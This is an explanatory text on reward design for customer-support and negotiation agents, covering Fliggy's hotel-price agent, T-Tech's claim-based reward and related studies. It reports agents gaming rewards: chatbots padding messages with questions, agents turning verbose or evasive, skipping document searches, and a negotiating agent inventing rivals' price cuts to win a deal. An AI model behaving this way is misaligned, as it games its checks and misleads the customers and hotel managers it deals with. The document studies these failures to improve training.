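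Suppose an operator opens the cracked-kettle order, sees that the refund went out on Tuesday, and tells the customer so. The reply is true and answers her question. But if the agent has no access to payment records, its training example contains only the conversation and the reply. Training makes "Tuesday" more probable after a message like hers, although nothing in the message indicates that day. The model can learn only that operators answer such questions with a day of the week, so it will give the next customer a plausible one. A vague reply that the refund was on its way would have been less helpful to the customer but a safer example for the model.

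The remedy depends on what information the agent lacks. One operator told a customer that her status would update within 96 hours. That rule wasn't in any of the agent's documents, so an editor added it. If the agent lacks a payment record, a developer has to give it access, though some records may have to stay private.

Removing the unsupported claims from the replies is quicker, but it worked badly at T-Tech. A model rewrote each reply in the operator's style, using only supported claims, and the team trained an agent to imitate the rewritten replies. That agent addressed what the customer wanted in 55.2% of test cases, compared with 80.4% for an agent that imitated filtered examples from GPT-5.5. Stoianov and colleagues instead used the operators' verified claims as part of the reward.

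The checking program also made mistakes. In a test on 100 examples, about a third of the gaps it reported were false alarms, and it missed a tenth of the real ones. If those rates held for all 8,680 claims, about 19% would lack support instead of 25%. The team preferred false alarms to missed gaps because people reviewed the findings before changing anything. Using the "free" replies still took work: a working day to analyse the report, about five days to edit the documents, and about a week to build new tools.

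### Customers who answer and customers who don't

Customers can judge things that no operator sees, but few leave ratings. Hong and Potteiger (2026), in *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings*, studied a month of support at a consumer-goods firm, where customers had rated 537 of 8,880 conversations, about 6%. They had GPT-4.1 read all the conversations and predict each customer's satisfaction on a five-point scale. The average predicted score was 3.62 for customers who had given a rating and 2.91 for the others.

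If that gap is real, a company that relies only on its survey will think its service is better than it is. However, Hong and Potteiger could test the predictions only on customers who had left ratings, so the size of the gap is uncertain. They also work for Dimension Labs, whose platform produced the scores. *Positivity Bias in Customer Satisfaction Ratings* (2018) found a gap in the same direction at a chat service, again by predicting the missing ratings.

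Surveys can also over-represent unhappy people. *How many federal employees are not satisfied?* (2025) looked at when people answered a six-week staff survey. Just under 35% of respondents were dissatisfied when it opened and just under 27% when it closed, which suggests that unhappy employees responded sooner and that those who never responded may have been happier. Customers may respond differently from employees, but a company shouldn't assume that customers who don't respond are dissatisfied either. It could phone a random sample of them and ask how satisfied they were.

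The ratings that customers do give often reflect something other than whether the problem was solved. Hong and Potteiger read 83 conversations in which a model's predicted rating was at least two points away from the customer's. In 29 of these, the customer's rating was much higher than predicted, although nobody had solved the problem during the conversation. For example, a customer whose free sample hadn't arrived received a case number and a promise of a response within two working days, and rated the conversation five out of five. The customer might have given a different rating after those two days.

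The model made the opposite mistake in another 23 conversations, where the bot was fluent and polite but didn't resolve the customer's request. One customer asked where to buy a 1.8 kg bag of a product, and the bot kept offering guidance without naming a shop. The model predicted a rating of four, but the customer gave a one. A company that fills in missing ratings with a model's predictions may therefore reward agents for sounding fluent and polite, which is easy for them to learn.

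### Reactions nobody asked for

Customers also give feedback by getting angry, asking again or leaving. Unlike surveys, this *implicit feedback* requires no extra work from them. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) tried to train chatbots on it in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*. They collected 14,232 exchanges between people and more than 40 chatbots, and computed rewards from how the people reacted. They rewarded positive sentiment, long conversations and laughter, which they measured by counting each "ha". They also rewarded the bots for asking questions.

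Ninety paid raters then talked to the new bots and scored them on five qualities, for a total of up to 35. A bot trained only on users' sentiment averaged 15.4, while one trained on their upvotes and downvotes averaged 13.0. The margins of error overlap, but the votes had the obvious weakness that users hardly ever cast them, even though the researchers had told them to.

Bots trained without a drift penalty exploited the rewards by asking a question in every turn and making every message as long as possible, with lines such as "where did you say to me?" Bots trained with the penalty wrote more normally and became noticeably more cheerful. They drew more of the rewarded reactions than the model they started from, but raters didn't give them higher scores for quality.

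In customer support, a long conversation is probably a bad sign. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) examined software developers' conversations with an AI system and found that those with negative sentiment lasted about ten turns, compared with about six for positive ones. A developer still typing after ten turns may just be stuck, and the same is likely true of a customer waiting for a refund.

Sentiment is also less reliable in support than in casual chat, because customers are often angry about the product before the conversation starts. *What sentiment analysis can't see* (2026), which covers 70,000 support conversations, reports that sentiment agreed with the customer's own favourable or unfavourable rating 74% of the time, compared with 91% for a model asked to predict satisfaction. Many of the errors in sentiment scoring were negative scores for conversations that the customer rated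 favourably.

What a customer says in the next message can be more informative than the message's mood. In an example from *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), a user asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence, and repeats that he wanted only yes or no. The method adds this complaint to the model's input and recalculates the probability of each word in the original answer. Training then encourages the words that became more probable and discourages those that became less probable, without anyone rating the answer.

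Users' complaints are easiest to use when the request is short and the mistake is obvious. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) trained models on the content of users' follow-up messages. This helped with short test questions but not with longer, more complex ones.

Leaving is harder to interpret than complaining. A customer who writes "thanks anyway" and disappears may look satisfied when she has given up. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) recommends trusting a user's verdict only when the user can check the result, and ignoring unclear reactions instead of guessing what they mean. A customer can tell whether a password reset worked, but not whether the bot described her legal rights correctly. Actions such as returning an item or cancelling a booking are less affected by politeness, but they come late and can have causes unrelated to the conversation.

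### Who speaks for the other side

The other party in a negotiation also has an opinion of how it went. Fliggy says it wants deals that suit both travellers and hotels, but Zhuang and colleagues don't mention anyone who judged replies on the hotels' behalf. Fliggy's business experts and negotiators could guess what a hotel manager would resent, but the agent was instructed to push prices down as far as possible.

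One objection to counting the manager's satisfaction is that the easiest way to please him is to pay more, so an agent trained to please him would spend the platform's money on good ratings. A manager who knew how the ratings were used could also give low ones, hoping for a softer agent next time. But he knows better than anyone whether he felt misled or bullied.

Comparing replies at the same price avoids much of this problem. A hotel manager could judge Fliggy's two 152-yuan replies, for example, without basing his answer on the price. He might also know whether nearby hotels really are cutting their prices. Managers who don't sell through the platform would have less reason to answer strategically, and could judge such pairs for a fee.

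The platform would still have to decide what to do when managers and its own negotiators disagree. A single reward model would hide these disagreements, so it would be better to store the two groups' choices separately. The platform might then let its negotiators choose among tactics but exclude any that most managers found misleading. This seems easier to defend than putting a value in yuan on a manager's good opinion.

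### Rating a turn or a whole conversation

The developer must also decide how much of a conversation to show judges at once. Fliggy's preference pairs compare single replies, but in its main evaluation experts rated whole conversations from 1 (unusable) to 5 (excellent). The 30 live conversations in that test contained about 150 turns, so rating every turn would have produced about five times as many judgements.

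Comparing single replies is also more precise. Both candidate replies follow the same conversation, so any difference between them comes from the replies. When two whole conversations go differently, the reason may be that one hotel manager was in a better mood. A low mark for a whole conversation also doesn't identify which of the model's five replies was at fault, so methods that learn from conversation-level ratings have to work that out.

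But a conversation can go badly even when each reply is good. An agent handling the cracked kettle might politely ask for the order number, then a photo, then the customer's preferred card. Raters could prefer each question to a blunter one, but after three of them the customer would still have no refund. Fliggy found a similar problem in its data. Many of its preference samples show the agent bargaining, and its developers warn that a model trained on them may keep bargaining after the manager has agreed.

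Whether to collect judgements of single turns or whole conversations also depends on who is available. Airbnb's operators have to choose a reply anyway, so asking them about single turns adds little work. Customers would tire of rating every message, but they can rate the whole conversation at the end. Someone who reads complete transcripts can judge both. After giving a conversation 2 out of 5, she can mark the reply where it went wrong, and the developer can then collect alternatives to that reply.

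## Building the reward from preferences, judges and rule checks

By this stage a developer may have thousands of preference pairs, a list of written rules, and some faults that only a reader can spot. PPO and GRPO need a single number for each attempt, so the developer has to combine these. The method determines how much reward the agent loses for breaking a rule in a reply that people would otherwise like.

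Fliggy's developers score each reply as a whole and then adjust the score for faults, while T-Tech's developers split each answer into factual claims.

### What Fliggy's three rewards score

Fliggy's method, *reward-enhanced policy optimization* (REPO), is a form of PPO that uses a reward model, an LLM judge and rule checks. The reward model, trained on the preference samples, gives each reply its main score. Zhuang and colleagues rely on this model to make the agent sound human, because a top negotiator's manner is hard to describe in instructions for the LLM judge.

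The judge starts at 0 and can only deduct points. In the published version of its instructions, which omits confidential details, the agent loses 5 points each for pressing an agitated manager on price without calming him, failing to press a calm one, and using an internal term. It loses 20 points for offering or accepting a price above the limit, and 20 for stepping outside its job, for example by contacting a colleague. The largest deductions, 30 points each, are for treating a manager's silence as agreement and for continuing to bargain after he has said yes. This last penalty corrects the over-bargaining that the preference samples encourage.

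The rule checks mostly search for text patterns. They catch leaked private reasoning, broken formats, mixed languages, repeated phrases and forbidden words such as "work-order". An optional check catches replies long enough to risk a timeout on the phone.

At Fliggy the judge enforces the price limit, though a program could in principle do it. Zhuang and colleagues say that the rule checks also cover business numbers, but in their list of problems, only the reward model and the judge handle prices. This may be because every request involves two prices, the one travellers see and the amount the hotel keeps. Finding "110" in a sentence with a pattern doesn't show which price the manager means.

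Judges and rules are quick to fix, and the team corrected two problems this way without new preference data. When the agent handled only one of several price requests in a call, they added the case and a penalty to the judge's instructions. When the agent said "work-order" to a hotel, they added a rule.

The published criteria have two gaps. First, they tell the judge to return 0 if any earlier turn contained a fault. This presumably avoids blaming a new reply for an old mistake, but after one slip every later reply gets 0, whatever the agent does. Second, they list no deduction for inventing facts about the market. In one sample, the trained agent tells an e-sports hotel that several nearby e-sports hotels have already lowered their prices, which it has no way of knowing. Zhuang and colleagues present this reply as better than the training example, which only asked for 128 yuan.

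### Scaling one score by the others

REPO adds the judge's score to the score from the rule checks and limits the sum, E, to the range from −n to n. If the reward model gives the reply a score of R, the total reward is

R × (1 + E/n) when R is positive

R × (1 − E/n) when R is negative

The sign changes so that a fault lowers the total whether the model score is positive or negative. Fliggy set n to 100. A reply with a model score of 2 gets a total of 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 if its combined check is −60, and 0 if the check is −100. A reply with a model score of −2 and a check of −60 gets −2 × 1.6 = −3.2.

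To reach −60, the agent would have to keep bargaining after a yes, offer to contact a colleague, and use two internal terms, all in one reply. A single price above the limit deducts only 20 points, which lowers the score by 20%, for example from 2 to 1.6. That reply would still score higher than one within the limit that the reward model scores at 1.5, even though the agent's instructions forbid prices above the limit outright.

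Multiplying prevents the agent from building up reward just by avoiding faults, since a dull reply that breaks no rule keeps its low score. If each rule it obeyed added a point, an agent could do well by saying very little. Zhuang and colleagues argue that adding different rewards together can be fragile, but they don't report training their own agent on a summed reward, so we don't know how much the multiplication contributed to their results.

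### What a score of zero teaches

Under this formula, a reply with a positive score from the reward model cannot have a total below zero, whatever rules it breaks. A clumsy reply that breaks no rules but has a model score of −0.5 keeps a total of −0.5, so it ranks below even the worst rule-breaking reply with a positive model score.

PPO compares each reward with a predicted reward, so giving a rule-breaking reply a 0 discourages it only if the prediction was higher. If the prediction is 1.5, a reward of 0 makes the reply less probable. But in a difficult call, where most replies get negative scores, the prediction might be −1, and the same 0 makes the rule-breaking reply more probable. Difficult calls are probably also where the agent has the strongest incentive to break a rule.

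Another problem with the formula is that its ranking of replies can depend on where the reward model places zero. Bradley-Terry scores are meaningful only relative to each other, so the preference data doesn't determine the zero point. Suppose two replies score 1.2 and 0.2, and the first loses 20% of its score for exceeding the price limit. It still wins, with 0.96. If the scores were 11.2 and 10.2, which fit the preference data equally well, the same 20% deduction would reduce the first reply's score to 8.96, and it would lose.

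The strength of every rule thus depends on the zero point of the reward model's scores. Rules barely matter near zero, because breaking them can lower a score of 0.1 by at most 0.1. A developer who uses this formula should probably choose the zero point deliberately, for example by shifting all scores so that a barely acceptable reply gets 0. For rules that the agent must never break, a fixed negative reward is safer, such as the −1 for exceeding the budget in the Amazon experiments.

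### How the Fliggy agent performed

A negotiation specialist, a linguist and a computer scientist together rated the agent on 30 real conversations, using a scale from 1 to 5. The untrained model averaged 3.43. DPO raised this to 3.80, GRPO to 4.30 and REPO to 4.63. According to an earlier version of the paper by Zhuang and colleagues, ordinary PPO lowered it to 3.33. The comparison between PPO and REPO is the most informative, because REPO is essentially PPO with the judge and the rule checks added.

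REPO produced at least one excellent reply in 20 of 30 conversations (66.67%), compared with 13 (43.33%) for GRPO and 3 for ordinary PPO. If the two sets of conversations were independent samples, chance alone would produce a gap the size of the one between REPO and GRPO about one time in ten. The gap between REPO and PPO is much too large to attribute to chance.

The experts also tested the models on 45 conversations in which an earlier model had made mistakes. This test included a model trained by imitating sample replies, a method known as supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

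| Training method | Fixed cleanly | Fixed, minor problem | Fixed, major problem | Not fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REPO | 34 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| GRPO | 20 | 6 | 6 | 13 |
| DPO | 18 | 10 | 14 | 3 |
| PPO | 15 | 10 | 14 | 6 |
| SFT | 14 | 9 | 19 | 3 |

SFT and DPO fixed as many mistakes as REPO did, but many of their fixes introduced a new problem. This is good evidence that REPO can repair known faults, but weaker evidence about new ones, because the test cases came from deployment and the team also revises the judge's instructions and the rules in response to mistakes seen there.

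The 2026 version of the paper adds a live test on 9,653 conversations. Zhuang and colleagues compared REPO with the company's existing dialogue system, which works by classifying what the manager wants. The share of calls in which the hotel responded to the agent's opening line rose from 46.72% to 58.86%. The share of price requests that ended in agreement rose from 19.32% to 25.26%, about the rate human negotiators achieve.

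These gains are large enough to matter to a business, but we can't tell which part of the reward produced them because the old and new systems differed in almost every way. The comparison excluded the models trained with SFT, DPO, PPO and GRPO because they hadn't met the company's requirements for stability and compliance. An agreement also counts as a success even if the agent got it by inventing price cuts at other hotels.

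### Scoring claims instead of replies

When a customer asks T-Tech's agent about a referral bonus, a pleasant reply with a wrong deadline is worse than useless. Stoianov and colleagues trained it with GRPO on 4,270 past conversations, starting from Alibaba's open Qwen3.6-27B model. For each answer, a judge based on GPT-5.5 estimates two shares. Precision, p, is the share of the answer's factual claims that are backed by evidence the agent retrieved in that attempt. Coverage, c, is the share of the operator's verified claims that the answer includes. The core of the reward is

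p × (0.3 + 0.7c)

The team had first tried F1, a standard way to combine two such shares, which equals 2pc / (p + c). F1 weights precision and coverage equally, which can put two answers in the wrong order. Suppose one answer leaves out half of what the operator said, but 90% of its claims have evidence. Another includes everything the operator said, but half of its claims have no evidence.

| Answer | p | c | F1 | T-Tech's core |
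|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete but well supported | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.643 | 0.585 |
| Complete but half unsupported | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.667 | 0.500 |

F1 scores the complete answer slightly higher, although a customer who acts on it may be relying on an invented deadline. T-Tech's core scores the other answer clearly higher.

The 0.3 gives credit to good answers that don't resemble the operator's. When coverage is zero, F1 is 0 however accurate the answer is, but T-Tech's core is 0.3p, so the agent still gains by being more accurate. Because the agent could collect this credit with accurate but irrelevant remarks, the final reward also lowers c and subtracts a small penalty when an answer doesn't address what the customer wanted.

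### Which parts of the reward helped

Stoianov and colleagues tested each version of the reward on 500 conversations that T-Tech's old bot failed to handle and passed to operators. The first column of figures below shows the share of text answers that a judge flagged for an unsupported or distorted statement or for breaking a response rule. The second shows how often the agent addressed the customer's need, which the researchers call *intent match*. The third shows the share of conversations that the agent answered in text instead of asking a question, handing over to an operator or leaving the topic.

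| Reward | Flagged answers | Intent match | Answered in text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage only | 76.7% | 86.8% | 81.2% |
| Precision only | 24.8% | 61.8% | 77.6% |
| F1 | 32.5% | 68.3% | 81.2% |
| F1, search bonus | 26.7% | 60.2% | 70.0% |
| F1, search bonus, rulebook penalty | 17.2% | 59.1% | 79.8% |
| New core, search bonus, rulebook penalty | 12.3% | 60.5% | 78.2% |
| New core, search bonus, weighted checks | 8.1% | 70.5% | 89.3% |
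| Final version, with length and format penalties | 8.6% | 71.5% | 88.9% |

When the reward measured only coverage, the agent learned to say as much as possible, since unsupported additions were not penalized. Rewarding only precision made it evasive, and it left parts of the question unanswered. The team also tried F1 with all the operators' claims as targets, including those the agent could not check. The share of flagged answers rose from 32.5% to 39.1%, which supports the decision to verify the claims first.

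Agents trained on F1 alone almost stopped searching the company's documents and answered from memory. The search bonus counters this by adding 0.2 × p × q, where q is the share of the relevant sections that the agent found. Doubling the bonus to 0.4 led to worse results, with 30.7% of answers flagged, probably because the reward is capped at 1. An agent with p and c both at 0.8 and a perfect search scores 0.96 with the smaller bonus, so it can still raise its score by removing unsupported claims. With the larger bonus, it already scores 1 and gains nothing by removing them.

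The rulebook penalty covers statements that are true but forbidden. For example, the agent's records may show the bonus of a customer who invited a friend, but the agent must not reveal it to that friend. A judge scores from 0 to 1 how well the answer follows the rules, and the program multiplies the reward by (0.4 + 0.6 × score). Adding this penalty cut the share of flagged answers by 9.5 percentage points. Part of that drop is expected because the judge in the test also counts broken rules.

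Replacing F1 with the new core, while keeping the bonus and penalty the same, reduced flagged answers from 17.2% to 12.3% and barely changed the other two measures. This is the paper's cleanest evidence for the formula.

### Turning reviewers' comments into checks

The improvement from 12.3% to 8.1% began when T-Tech's support-quality assessors reviewed 674 of the agent's answers and commented on what was wrong with them. In some answers, the agent had confused the inviter with the invited friend, left out when a bonus would arrive, or ignored a customer's frustration. The team grouped the comments, dropped matters of taste such as the choice of greeting, and wrote 14 yes-or-no checks for the errors that kept coming up.

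They then ran the checks on the agent's answers and on operators' replies to the same customers. They kept a check only if it flagged more than 5% of the agent's answers and flagged the agent clearly more often than the operators. Ten of the 14 passed. The filter is sensible because a check that flags experienced operators just as often may be measuring something that customers don't mind.

Each check has a weight between 0.1 and 0.5, with the highest weight for breaking a mandatory rule or disclosing restricted information. The weights of all the faults in an answer add up to a severity of at most 1, and the program multiplies the reward by 0.4 + 0.6 × (1 − severity). The answer that scored 0.585 above would keep 70% of its reward, or about 0.41, if it disclosed restricted information once.

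Like Fliggy's formula, this one never gives a good answer a negative reward for breaking rules. It is more lenient than Fliggy's because it can't reduce the reward to zero either. An answer with perfect precision and coverage keeps 0.4 even if it fails every check, which is slightly more than the 0.39 for an answer that passes every check with a precision of 0.6 and a coverage of 0.5. GRPO then compares each attempt with the average of eight attempts at the same conversation, so the update can still reinforce an answer with a forbidden disclosure if the other seven score low enough.

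Replacing the rulebook penalty with these checks also raised intent match by 10 points. Some of this rise is expected, because the new penalty includes a deduction for missing what the customer wanted. Stoianov and colleagues tested the checks only as a group, so it isn't known which of them produced the gains.

### More answers, but fewer that fit

After training with the final reward, the agent still addressed the customer's need less often than the models it was meant to improve on. Its intent match was 71.5%, compared with 86.0% for GPT-5.5 and 80.4% for the agent that imitated its filtered examples. Qwen3.6-27B had an intent match of 89.0% before training, although the judge flagged 68.6% of its text answers.

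By these percentages, the imitating agent answered about 301 of 500 conversations in text, and the judge flagged about 41 of those answers. The final agent answered about 445, of which the judge flagged about 38. It gave many more acceptable answers without giving more bad ones, but it met the customer's need in only about 358 conversations, compared with 402 for the imitating agent.

How the reward treats other outcomes may explain some of this. Handing a customer to an operator earned reward only if the latest message matched a list of phrases used to ask for a person, or if the case seemed to need neither documents nor customer records. The final version also gave less reward for handing over when another attempt at the same conversation had produced a better-scoring text answer. Training on this reward encourages the agent to keep answering. All 500 conversations had gone to a human operator,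 who can do things for customers that the agent can't.

Starting from the imitating agent instead of the untrained model reduced the trade-off. With the same final reward, 9.4% of that version's answers were flagged and its intent match was 74.2%, but it answered only 77.0% of conversations in text. After live trials, T-Tech deployed the version that started from the untrained model.

All of these figures depend on automated judges, and GPT-5.5 was the judge both in training and in the test. To check it, the team compared its verdicts with human reviews of 1,025 other answers. Of the answers it flagged, 83% had also drawn an objection from at least one reviewer, and it flagged 74% of the answers that reviewers objected to. The team examined all 291 disagreements and found that the judge had missed a real error in 103, while in 70 the reviewers had objected to currency symbols that the annotation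 software had garbled.

Stoianov and colleagues also repeated the comparison with three other judges. All three flagged fewer errors in the final agent's answers than in the imitating agent's. But the share of the final agent's answers they flagged ranged from 1.5% with Kimi K3, a Chinese open model, to 9.5% with GPT-5.2. The ranking looks solid, but a figure such as "8.6% of answers contain an error" depends heavily on the choice of judge.

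### Where the judge's criteria come from

*Reward Design with Language Models* (2023), which predates all of these systems, gave a language model examples of a negotiating style and used its judgements of negotiations to train an agent in that style. The agent learned the familiar task of dividing books, hats and balls. The paper tested four styles: versatile, push-over, competitive and stubborn.

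In the sample negotiations, the competitive agent insists on the hat and all three balls, which gives it 10 points and its partner 3. The push-over accepts only the balls, for 3 points, and lets its partner have 10. The stubborn agent repeats the same demand until the talks fail and both sides get nothing. A reward based on points would be unlikely to produce a push-over. Using the judge, the researchers could reward styles that were easier to show than to calculate, including one that loses the deal.

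Later developers have mostly written out their criteria. Meituan, a Chinese delivery and local-services company, trained its own judge to assess tone and conversational quality in customer support. It divides a conversation into three stages, each with different criteria, marks every criterion 0 or 1, and converts the marks into a score between 0 and 1.

Meituan trained this judge by reinforcement learning on human marks and reports that the judge agrees with them more than 85% of the time. This figure is hard to interpret because most of the human marks were positive. If people mark 85 out of 100 replies as good, a judge that approves every reply will agree with them 85% of the time. Meituan noticed that its judge leaned towards approval and changed the judge's training reward so that different kinds of mistake could carry different penalties.

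Training the judge improved the agent's replies by most measures but made the agent worse at giving customers what they came for. A similar pattern appeared at T-Tech. With an untrained judge, 63.1% of results were usable, slightly below the 65% of a baseline that relied on text similarity, and 3.1% had serious problems, compared with none for the baseline. With the trained judge, usable results rose to 70%, the serious problems disappeared, and accuracy rose from 79.09% to 85.15%, but the solution rate fell from 78.57% to 72.14%.

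For questions with a known solution, Meituan used a simpler reward that adds four scores, each between 0.1 and 1, for the solution, the source the agent cited, the wording, and the length of its private reasoning. A reply with the wrong solution and full marks for the rest gets 3.1, the same as a reply that repeats an earlier message but has the right solution and full marks otherwise. T-Tech's formula multiplies everything else by precision, so good coverage can't make up for a reply's lack of support. Meituan's additive reward raised accuracy in one scenario involving delivery riders from 70.83% to 71.88%, about half a point more than imitation did.

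*Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue* (Gao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes OlaMind, a ByteDance system in which a language model writes new criteria for every conversation. The model reads the company's service policy and sample replies from several other models, then lists what a reply to that customer should and shouldn't do. Desirable items get a weight from 1 to 5, and faults get −1 or −2. A judge checks the reply against each item and combines the results into one reward.

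For the cracked kettle, the list might give 5 points for confirming the £32 refund and 3 for apologising for the unanswered message, and take off 2 for asking for an order number the customer has already given. If the judge adds these up, a reply that confirms the refund but asks the needless question gets 3 points, the same as a reply that only apologises. Meituan's staff can read their criteria once and argue about them, but nobody can do that for thousands of separate lists, so in practice the model sets the weight of an apology relative to a refund.

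The rubric's largest penalty is also small compared with its largest reward. ByteDance deals with serious faults in a second round of training, which adds penalties for excessive length, forbidden terms, invented facts and business risks such as promising too much. After the first round, the agent scored 4.25 out of 5 for dialogue quality, but 38.1% of its replies in a test for invented or inconsistent statements contained one. After the second, quality had dropped slightly to 4.03 and the error rate had fallen to 19.7%.

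Gao and colleagues then removed one reward at a time. Without the rubric, the agent scored slightly lower on following company policy (4.10 instead of 4.19) and lower on using its tools (3.90 instead of 4.11), while the rate of invented statements stayed the same. Without the penalty for business risks, such risks appeared in 16.2% of replies in the relevant test instead of 8.7%. Removing the penalty for invented statements raised their rate to 32.7% according to the paper's table, or 27.7% according to its text. A general rubric evidently doesn't replace checks for specific faults.

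The two penalties use the same detection methods as the test, so the agent was trained on something very close to what the test measures. The method for detecting invented statements agrees with human experts 82.6% of the time, so an agent could learn to exploit its errors. Evidence from outside the test is therefore more convincing. In a live trial on 14,100 community-support sessions, the rate at which users marked their problem as resolved was 28.92% higher than with the existing system. Reviewers who checked conversations by hand each day after the launch found invented statements in fewer than 10% of them.

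## Training over whole conversations

Fliggy's reward model and T-Tech's claim checks score one reply at a time, but a negotiation's outcome can depend on a message that looks unremarkable when the agent sends it. Suppose a company's agent is buying office chairs and may pay up to £100 each. The supplier asks for £120 but would accept £85 for delivery this week or £75 for delivery next month. The agent doesn't know this. It could reply that £80 is its final offer, or ask whether the price depends on the delivery date.

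A developer who wants low prices might reward each turn by how far the agent's offer is below its £100 limit. The final offer of £80 then earns 20 points and the question earns nothing. Someone comparing the two messages might also prefer the offer, since it is clear and firm while the question makes no visible progress. But the supplier can't accept £80 this week, so he leaves when he hears that the offer is final. If the agent asks its question instead, he mentions next month and they settle at £78, which is £22 a chair below the limit. The turn-by-turn reward therefore gives the higher score to the message that loses the deal.

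Rewarding only the final result avoids this mistake but creates another problem. Suppose the agent offers £95 in its second message. The supplier then has no reason to accept less, and after a long argument they agree on £95 in the ninth turn. Plain GRPO gives all the agent's messages the same low score, including the sensible ones that followed the concession. Working out which messages deserve the credit or blame is called *credit assignment*. With enough attempts, early offers of £95 will turn up mostly in bad deals, so training can eventually identify them. But every attempt is a full conversation, so this is slow and expensive.

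### Comparing finished conversations

*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Lang, Calandriello and colleagues, 2024) argues that raters should judge only finished conversations, because a message's value depends on what happens later. For example, a seller's high opening price may look unreasonable until the buyer agrees to pay well. When a chatbot asks a question instead of answering one, it may look unhelpful until the customer's reply allows it to give the right answer.

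In *multi-turn preference optimization* (MTPO), the policy holds two complete conversations from the same starting point. A preference model, trained beforehand on pairs of finished conversations, estimates how likely a judge is to prefer one to the other. At each turn, a second network reads the conversation so far and predicts the result of that comparison. A message gets credit if it raises the predicted chance that its conversation will be preferred. If asking the supplier about delivery raises that chance from 50% to 65%, the question earns roughly 15 points of credit, even though it didn't change the price.

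Because the preference model compares conversations directly, it doesn't need the single scale that the Bradley-Terry formula puts them on. It can therefore represent a judge who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. MTPO looks for a policy that no other policy would beat more than half the time. Lang and colleagues prove that MTPO converges on such a policy if training includes a drift penalty and the problem is small enough to list in a table.

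A version of the method for language models was tested on Education Dialogue, in which a teacher explains a topic to a student who may learn best from discussion, lectures or practical work. The teacher isn't told which suits the student. Google's Gemini Ultra wrote the sample conversations and chose the better one in each pair, so the experiment used no human preferences. Small T5 models, with 770 million or 3 billion parameters, played the teacher and the student.

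With the larger models, a teacher trained with a reward model for whole conversations beat one trained with a reward model for single turns in 82% of comparisons judged by Gemini Ultra. A teacher trained with the best version of MTPO beat the one trained with the whole-conversation reward model in 86%. With the smaller models, the figures were 55% and 71%. Gemini Ultra also supplied the training labels, so these results show that the method can learn one model's preferences, but they don't show that students would learn more.

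The researchers also tried scoring single turns more carefully, by taking two possible replies, letting both conversations run to the end, and comparing the results. A policy trained on these comparisons still lost to one trained with the whole-conversation reward model about 59% of the time, according to a smaller judge. One reason they suggest is that such estimates go out of date as the policy changes. For example, asking about delivery dates becomes useful only once the agent has learned to bargain over them instead of ignoring the answer.

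The other test, Car Dealer, comes from *LMRL Gym* (2023), a collection of conversational tasks for reinforcement learning. The agent tries to sell a car for as much as possible. Training directly on the sale price gave an average score of 58.4. MTPO reached 58.6 using a preference model trained only on which of two conversations was better. Training with an ordinary reward model learned from comparisons gave 53.2.

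This is encouraging for a company whose sales manager can say which of two contracts she prefers but can't put weights on their terms. However, a program generated the Car Dealer comparisons from the sale prices, whereas a manager's choices would also reflect her mistakes and her preference for polite conversations.

### Rewriting a poor turn in hindsight

MTPO needs a supply of new conversations, but a company may have only its old ones, many of which went badly. Hong, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations*, start from the observation that a language model is better at spotting a poor message once it has seen how the other person reacted. They turn this into training data in several steps:

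1. A language model reads a finished conversation, picks out a weak message by the agent and writes a different one.
2. A second model continues the conversation from the new message to the end, writing both sides.
3. A judge scores the new conversation, using examples from the original data and their scores as a guide.
4. The agent trains on the old and new conversations together, without talking to anyone.

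In the chair negotiation, the first model's input would show that the supplier left after the "final" £80. The model might replace that message with the question about delivery, and the second model would then simulate the supplier's answer.

One conversation may have a good opening and a bad ending, and another the reverse. The training method works back from the final score and estimates the value of each point in a conversation from the value of the best continuation it has data for. The agent can therefore combine an opening from one conversation with an ending from another, which it couldn't do reliably by imitating either.

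The imagined responses are the least reliable part of this method. Hong and colleagues found that many ready-made language models simulated people who were too agreeable and too formal, which made the new messages look more successful than they would have been. So they trained the second model on the original human conversations. They also trained a "hard" version on the lowest-scoring quarter of conversations and used it for some of the continuations, so that the agent would encounter resistance.

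The method was designed for mental-health support and for persuading people to donate to charity, and in a user study it did better than existing dialogue agents. As in negotiation, the other person's reaction matters more in these tasks than any single correct answer. A support department could apply the same steps to its logs, but the rewritten conversations would reflect any gaps in the data its models learned from. If no recorded supplier ever gave a discount for late delivery, the second model would have little basis for simulating one who does.

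### Which turns to reward

In customer support, developers often know some of the actions a correct conversation should contain, so they can reward the agent for each one. *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues, 2026) tried this on the airline tasks in tau-bench, where a program checks the final database against the expected one. The initial scheme gave 1 point for an expected action with the right details, 0.3 for looking something up, 0.1 for an unexpected change to a booking, and small penalties for errors and repeated actions.

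The scheme made the agent worse. The table shows the share of test conversations in which Alibaba's Qwen3-30B left the database in the correct state. MT-GRPO is a variant of GRPO that compares the rewards of different attempts turn by turn, then adds a comparison of their final results.

| Training | Correct |
|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 58.0% |
| GRPO, final result only | 54.0% |
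| MT-GRPO, final result only | 68.0% |
| MT-GRPO, initial turn rewards | 54.0% |
| Initial turn rewards, with later rewards discounted | 56.5% |
| Calibrated turn rewards | 69.5% |

To find out what had gone wrong, Modecrua and colleagues examined 5,952 training attempts. Expected actions with the right details appeared in 68.4% of successful attempts and 1.3% of failed ones, which justified rewarding them with a point. Lookups were almost equally common in both (50.1% and 50.0%), because an agent has to look up a booking whether or not it later handles it correctly, so the researchers cut the reward for lookups to 0. Unexpected changes to bookings were slightly more common in failed attempts, so they replaced the reward of 0.1 for these changes with a penalty of 0.1.

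Training had also, on balance, discouraged lookups, which the agent needed, despite the small reward for them. In a failed attempt, a lookup might gain 0.05 from the turn reward and lose 0.87 because of the final result. The researchers therefore reduced the weight of the final result and checked whether the combined signal encouraged or discouraged each kind of action as intended. They call this cycle of measuring, adjusting and checking *iterative reward calibration*.

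They also found errors in the program that matched the agent's actions to the expected ones. Two equivalent requests could list their details in different orders, or one could store a number as text. Correcting for these differences removed 23.5% of the false matches.

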